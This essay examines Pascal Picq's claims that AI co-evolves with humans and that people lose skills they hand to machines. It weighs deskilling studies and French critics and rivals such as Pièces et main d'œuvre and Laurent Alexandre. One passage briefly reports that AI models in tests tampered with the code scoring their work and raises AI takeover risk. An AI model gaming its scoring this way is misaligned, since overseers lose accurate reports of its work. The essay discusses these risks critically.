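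Commercial AI models meet the conditions more loosely. They vary, developers often build new ones from the weights or outputs of old ones, and firms keep the ones that succeed. However, engineers make most of the changes on purpose, so the process is closer to pigeon breeding than to natural selection. Picq himself says in the 2017 book that evolutionary novelty comes from new traits that arise without a plan.

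For humans and machines to co-evolve in the biological sense, machines would also have to change which traits people pass on to their children, and there is no good evidence yet that AI does so. Machines are already changing which skills people learn and teach, so Picq's third co-evolution is believable as cultural change, but its biological side is still a guess.

### Why Picq rejects enhancement

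Picq told Dassault Systèmes that he did not expect people to augment themselves because natural human development had peaked. He was rejecting a forecast, which leaves open whether enhancement would be wrong.

Picq's other work is friendlier to transhumanism. In a passage on the publisher's page for his 2017 book, he writes that new technologies let us improve bodies and minds that have reached "the outer reaches of their 'natural' evolution". Two years later, he attributes nearly the same premise to the transhumanists. 2 Seas Agency's *The New Age For Humanity*, a literary agency's page for his 2018 book, says people must take transhumanism seriously and links it to "a third coevolution", whereas the interview sets the third co-evolution against transhumanist ideas. The agency's blurb is weak evidence of Picq's opinion, but the 2017 passage is attributed to him. À contretemps' *L'IA et les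 chimpanzés du futur*, a hostile review article, quotes a still milder sentence from Picq in connection with the 2019 book. In it, he describes a decade of possibilities "while awaiting the promises of transhumanism" and adds that technology will not be enough without an evolutionary vision that brings human, animal and artificial intelligences together.

On the most consistent reading, Picq takes transhumanism seriously as a sign of change but doubts that the change will lead to implants and other additions to the body. In the 2017 book he prefers "augmented intelligence" to artificial intelligence and calls it "our only chance", by which he seems to mean people thinking better with the help of machines outside the body.

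Picq's reply does not answer Kevin Warwick, who wanted implants because machines were overtaking people. That argument works whether or not human development has peaked. A better objection would have been the second premise of Picq's own warning, that people lose the abilities they stop using. If that is true, an implant that translates will weaken its owner's French as surely as a phone does, and the implant is harder to set aside.

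### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

When Picq published the book, there was little direct evidence about AI and lost skills. There is more now, including a 2025 study of doctors by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with unaided ones from the three months after.

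Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The drop of six percentage points remained statistically significant after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. In the examinations that used the AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, still below the original figure.

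This is what Picq's second premise predicts, but the study can't show that the AI caused the drop. It compared two periods instead of assigning some doctors to use AI and others not to. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The researchers suggest that doctors used to the AI may become less focused and less motivated without it. That would be bad for patients, but probably easier to reverse than a lost skill.

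Picq's warning also covers people who never learn a skill because a machine is there from the start. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic. They randomly assigned 52 software developers to work with or without an AI assistant on two tasks using a programming library new to them. All then took a quiz without help. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

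Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the Polish study. But it covers a single library, and the quiz came too soon after the task to show much about what the developers would know a year later. The differences within the AI group matter most for Picq's argument. People who handed the task over to the assistant, or came to rely on it as they went, averaged below 40 per cent. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged 65 per cent or more, about the same as the group without AI. These subgroups were tiny, and because people chose their own way of working, the more curious developers might have scored higher anyway. Still, the pattern fits Picq's claim that the harm depends on how people interact with machines. "Laziness" also seems too blunt a word, because some low scorers worked hard at getting the assistant to fix their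 errors.

### Does the threat come from the machines?

Picq told Dassault Systèmes that the threat "will not come from the machines but from how we interact with them". Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees it differently and has publicly given a substantial probability to an AI takeover. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Such a model could be dangerous even to people who had kept all their skills. One expert's forecast, however well informed, does not settle the matter, but in tests some AI models have already tampered with the code that scores their work instead of doing the task.

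Picq could reply that people design the training, choose what to reward and decide when to release the result, so the threat still comes from human conduct. That is true, but if "how we interact with them" includes everything involved in building a machine, his claim is true only by definition, because no danger could ever count as coming from a machine. People also design bridges, but when one collapses because of a flaw in the steel, engineers still need to examine the steel.

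The fourth premise of his argument has a related difficulty. A machine can have people in its power only if it can use their dependence for some end. A machine with no aims of its own can't do that, so the power goes to whoever owns or controls it. If it does have aims, part of the danger lies in what they are, which is Christiano's concern. Picq came close to admitting this in 2017, when he wrote of a "Darwinian digital space" that increasingly escapes human control, which is more than a tool that people have grown too attached to.

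Picq could give a better reply by accepting that machines may be dangerous in themselves and pointing out that dependence makes the danger worse. People can catch a misbehaving system only if they understand the work well enough to check it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers who learned least did worst at finding errors, the skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes code.

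## How reviewers, interviewers and opponents responded

Independent reviews of *L'intelligence artificielle et les chimpanzés du futur* are hard to find, as is French press and radio coverage from 2019 and 2020. The publisher has since described the book as a great success, but even excellent sales would not show whether readers accepted its argument. The longest response to the 2019 book is a friendly interview by a software company. The most detailed criticism of Picq's ideas about machines concerns his 2017 book.

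### A company interview and a passing insult

Dassault Systèmes interviewed Picq for its 2018 annual report and put the text on its blog in June 2019. The first question was about "the critical factors surrounding the acceptance" of AI. In that wording, acceptance is the goal and the question is what stands in the way. The other four questions were whether machines evolve as animals do, how co-evolution differs from co-adaptation, what other examples of co-evolution there are, and where the title phrase came from.

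These questions bring out Picq's ideas well. But the interviewer never asked who would own the machines, whose jobs they would take or who would answer for their mistakes. Picq warns of enslavement in his last answer, and the interview ends there, though a journalist would probably have asked how this would happen.

Readers don't expect a tough interview in an annual report, so Picq deserves credit for raising enslavement in one. He also said plenty that the company could use. He said that he saw the collective intelligence of apes, individual fulfilment and "augmented cognitive capacities" in the latest management practices, and that platform economies were driving businesses into "new entrepreneurial ecosystems". He did not mention any employees who had done badly out of these practices or platform economies.

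The clearest independent comment on the book is rude and only a few lines long. In January 2026 À contretemps published Sébastien Navarro's review of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* ("The Desert of Ourselves"), a 2025 book on AI by the philosopher Éric Sadin. Navarro starts with a quick history of French books on AI, in which he calls Picq a *technolâtre*, a worshipper of technology, and his book a *brouet muskophile*, roughly "Musk-loving gruel". He also mocks Picq for drawing a straight line from flint to silicon.

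The remark about Elon Musk does not fit Picq, because Musk founded a company to connect brains to computers, whereas Picq told Dassault Systèmes that he did not expect people to augment themselves with technology. The remark about flint is fairer, since Picq does liken new technologies to stone tools.

Sadin, whose book Navarro admires, shares Picq's main worry. He describes a *déprise de nous-mêmes*, a letting go of ourselves, in which machines have taken over one task after another and weakened people's physical and mental abilities. He thinks this loss is irreversible once it starts, except where determined individuals and groups resist, while Picq thinks people can still avoid it.

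So Navarro can't be hostile to the warning itself. A story he tells about his own village suggests that he disagrees with Picq's focus on laziness, because the man in it wanted to do the work. The man, who looks after the village's green spaces, was happily thinking up the information panels for a future arboretum until his superior told him to drop it because AI would do the job faster and better.

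### The attack on the 2017 book

Pièces et main d'œuvre had made a similar complaint at much greater length in September 2017, in its review of *Qui va prendre le pouvoir ?*. The group dismissed Picq's portraits of apes and monkeys as clichés and directed most of its anger at what he wrote about machines. Other reviewers liked the book. *Le Monde* titled its article "Jungle numérique : suivez le singe" ("Digital jungle: follow the ape") and concluded that life among robots might even be good news if the wealth they produced paid for an income for everyone. *Revue Politique et Parlementaire* quoted Picq's remark that when political speeches no longer offer a programme or hope, only behaviour is left, and politics returns to the coalitions and betrayals of chimpanzees.

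The group began with Picq's claim, in his introduction, that a new phase of "human evolution" has just begun. It replies that he is describing a technological and industrial runaway produced by a particular class of people: scientists, engineers, technicians, managers and entrepreneurs. Calling this evolution makes it look as though nobody chose it. When a supermarket replaces its cashiers with automatic tills, one of Picq's own examples, somebody has compared the costs and ordered the change. Biological evolution, such as the lengthening of a finch's beak over many generations, involves no such decision.

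The group treats "adapting" as a euphemism for drifting, like a wreck carried downstream, and calls Picq a "propagandiste de la soumission" (propagandist of submission). In its view, he thinks resistance is futile because evolution can't be stopped, and wrong because evolution is taking us somewhere good. Picq's own statements gave the group some grounds for this criticism. He wrote of a connected, globalised society "qui s'impose à nous" (which is imposing itself on us). Asked whether to be anxious or glad about the upheavals, he said neither, because we have to adapt. The group compares this advice to the behaviour of Gribouille, a proverbial French simpleton who jumps into the water to get out of the rain, because it sees Picq as telling people to make themselves more like machines so that machines will not enslave them.

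The group's most serious objection is about ownership. It argues that people are struggling against the machines' masters, meaning the financiers, designers and operators who use machines for their own ends, rather than the machines themselves. It does not expect public ownership to help, and wants to destroy the machinery instead of sharing it. No general assembly could run the internet or the railways, the group argues, so experts will control such systems whoever owns them on paper. It expects the income for all that *Le Monde* welcomed to be a small allowance that will keep surplus people quiet for as long as there are enough of them to cause trouble.

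The argument about railways proves less than the group thinks. Passengers don't drive the trains, but they elect governments that set safety rules, inspect the track and in many countries control some fares. This gives passengers some control, though it is imperfect and experts have a large say in it. Like Dassault Systèmes, the group also had something to sell, and its review ends by recommending its own manifesto, at 20 euros.

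### Which objections carry over

The complaint about "human evolution" also applies to what Picq said about the 2019 book. He told Dassault Systèmes that part of AI "is already evolving", and mentioned engineers only once, to say that the best of them can augment the machines' capabilities. Otherwise, the machines in his account seem to develop on their own, and he says little about the people who pay for them.

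Picq understands evolution better than this vocabulary suggests. In a 2016 interview that he reused in the 2017 book, he called humans the actors in these upheavals, "pas toujours conscients" (not always aware of what they are doing). He took from Darwin the lesson that what people do now limits what later generations can do. Someone who thinks this cannot also think the outcome is fixed. The group quotes the passage but never considers that it might count in his favour.

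The charge that adapting means submitting carries over less well, and Picq's best reply to it is his rejection of transhumanism. Pièces et main d'œuvre had classed him with Kevin Warwick, the American futurist Ray Kurzweil and Laurent Alexandre as transhumanists who want people to merge with machines. But someone who believed in submitting to whatever technology made possible would have to accept implants as the next step, and Picq does not believe in that future. He evidently thinks people can adopt some technologies and reject others. In the Nantes lecture, he even uses his critics' word, "soumissions", when he raises the effects of attention algorithms.

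The reply is only partly convincing, because Picq was only rejecting a forecast. The group could answer that he still means to go along with events and just expects them to lead somewhere else.

Picq's rejection of transhumanism doesn't answer the objection about owners, which applies fully to the 2019 book. A person can keep an entirely natural brain and still lose their work to a company's software. Picq says the threat comes from "how we interact" with machines, but his "we" includes both the man with the arboretum panels and the superior who took them away from him.

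### Laurent Alexandre and the race to keep up

Critics describe Picq as a propagandist, but he sounds less like one than Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon who co-founded the French health website Doctissimo. In *La Guerre des intelligences* (2017), Alexandre predicted that by 2035 people who wanted to keep up with AI would have to choose between "biological eugenics or electronic neuroaugmentation". Worldcrunch's *Artificial Intelligence will disrupt entire parts of our lives*, an analysis of the book, explains that the first means selecting and improving embryos for higher intelligence, the second means brain implants, and people could have both. Alexandre also thought that schools had barely changed in a century, and he wanted them to use genetics and AI to fit teaching to each child, as doctors fit treatments to cancer patients.

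Alexandre called those who would hold out "les amish de l'intelligence" and expected them to remain a minority. According to Luc Picard's review in *Hegel*, *La Guerre des Intelligences*, he thought humanity would then quickly split into people with extremely high IQs and people so far behind that the state would have to support them. This is close to Warwick's remark about chimpanzees, but far from how Picq used it. Picard, an emeritus professor of neuroradiology, found some of the forecasts in Alexandre's book impressive but probably exaggerated.

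Worldcrunch reports that Alexandre denounced the plans of Californian transhumanists more than he shared them, and that he ended the book by urging his children not to be taken in by "deadly utopias". Miailhe (2018), in *The Geopolitics of AI and Robotics*, asked him whether anyone could regulate AI. Alexandre answered that rivalry between companies and between states made it impossible to halt research and extremely complicated to regulate it. When Musk called for strong American rules, several Silicon Valley bosses immediately replied that these would let China develop AI unchallenged.

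This is a better argument for adapting than anything Picq takes from biology, because it explains how people could fail to stop something that none of them wanted. Each country would accept a slower pace if the others did too, but none wants to slow down alone. Still, rivals have sometimes agreed on limits. In 1963, during an arms race, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to enforce, since a data centre is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

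Alexandre and Picq disagree most plainly about leisure. Alexandre told Miailhe that the slogan "jobs for robots, life for us", which sums up Picq's "reasonable utopia" well, was dangerous. He cited David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which holds that each country gains by concentrating on what it does relatively best and trading for the rest. By the same logic, he argued, machines should process data while humans look after one another. AI would work out the treatment for a child with leukaemia, and a nurse would hold the child's hand.

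Alexandre thought that specialising in kindness would be suicidal for humanity as a whole, like an arms industry making only fireworks in the age of the atomic bomb. He argued that AI was unlikely to stay aligned with human values for ever, and that people would then have no means of defending themselves. He therefore warned against entrusting everything to "silicon brains", which is nearly Picq's warning. But Picq argues that unused abilities waste away, whereas Alexandre thought humans would need those abilities in a struggle for power and doubted that natural ones would be enough.

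### Alexandre in 2026

In the 2017 book, Alexandre did not expect AI to approach the versatility of the human brain before 2030. By November 2026 he was predicting that it would surpass the intelligence of all humans in 2027, though at one point he said almost all humans. Colombain (2026) reports the prediction in *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*, which covers an interview about *IA, la présidentielle de la dernière chance* ("AI, the last-chance presidential election"), a book Alexandre co-wrote. In the interview, Alexandre also calls on the state to dismiss every senior official who does not understand AI.

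His proposals now concern the government and the universities rather than embryos and implants. In another interview, 21News' *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe*, he accuses universities of sending young people to the slaughter by preparing them for the wrong jobs, and calls for self-teaching, very short courses and a "choreographic" mastery of AI systems. Picq might agree about mastery, but very short courses are harder to reconcile with his warning that people keep only the abilities they use, because people also need time to acquire those abilities before a machine takes over the practice.

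Alexandre has moved closer to Picq on control. In the November interview he said that AI could rationally govern better than politicians, but that giving it power would be extremely dangerous. He wants limits that prevent AI from improving itself unchecked or making decisions without human permission. These limits are more specific than anything in Picq's call to "co-evolve intelligently". They would also face the obstacle Alexandre described in 2018, because a country that imposed them alone might fall behind one that didn't.

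### Adapting, shaping or refusing

Alexandre, Picq and the Grenoble group Pièces et main d'œuvre disagree about how much choice people still have. In 2018 Alexandre thought that competition had made powerful AI inevitable, so people had to change themselves to keep up. His newer demand for limits suggests that he now sees a little more choice. Pièces et main d'œuvre thinks that people can refuse the machinery because they made it. Picq accepts that the machines are coming but thinks that how people live with them is still open.

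Anyone who refuses AI while others adopt it, whether a translator or a whole country, loses a lot, as Alexandre would point out. But people can also refuse particular uses. A school can keep AI out of its exams and still teach pupils how to use it, and a hospital can reject a diagnostic system that makes its doctors worse. The group would find such refusals far too timid, but shaping a technology consists largely of them, because people who can't turn down any use of AI can only adapt to it.

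Picq's position therefore depends on who can say no. The man in Navarro's village wanted to keep using his own mind, as Picq recommends, but his superior overruled him. To keep his panels, he would have needed a more sympathetic boss, a union agreement or a vote of the local council.
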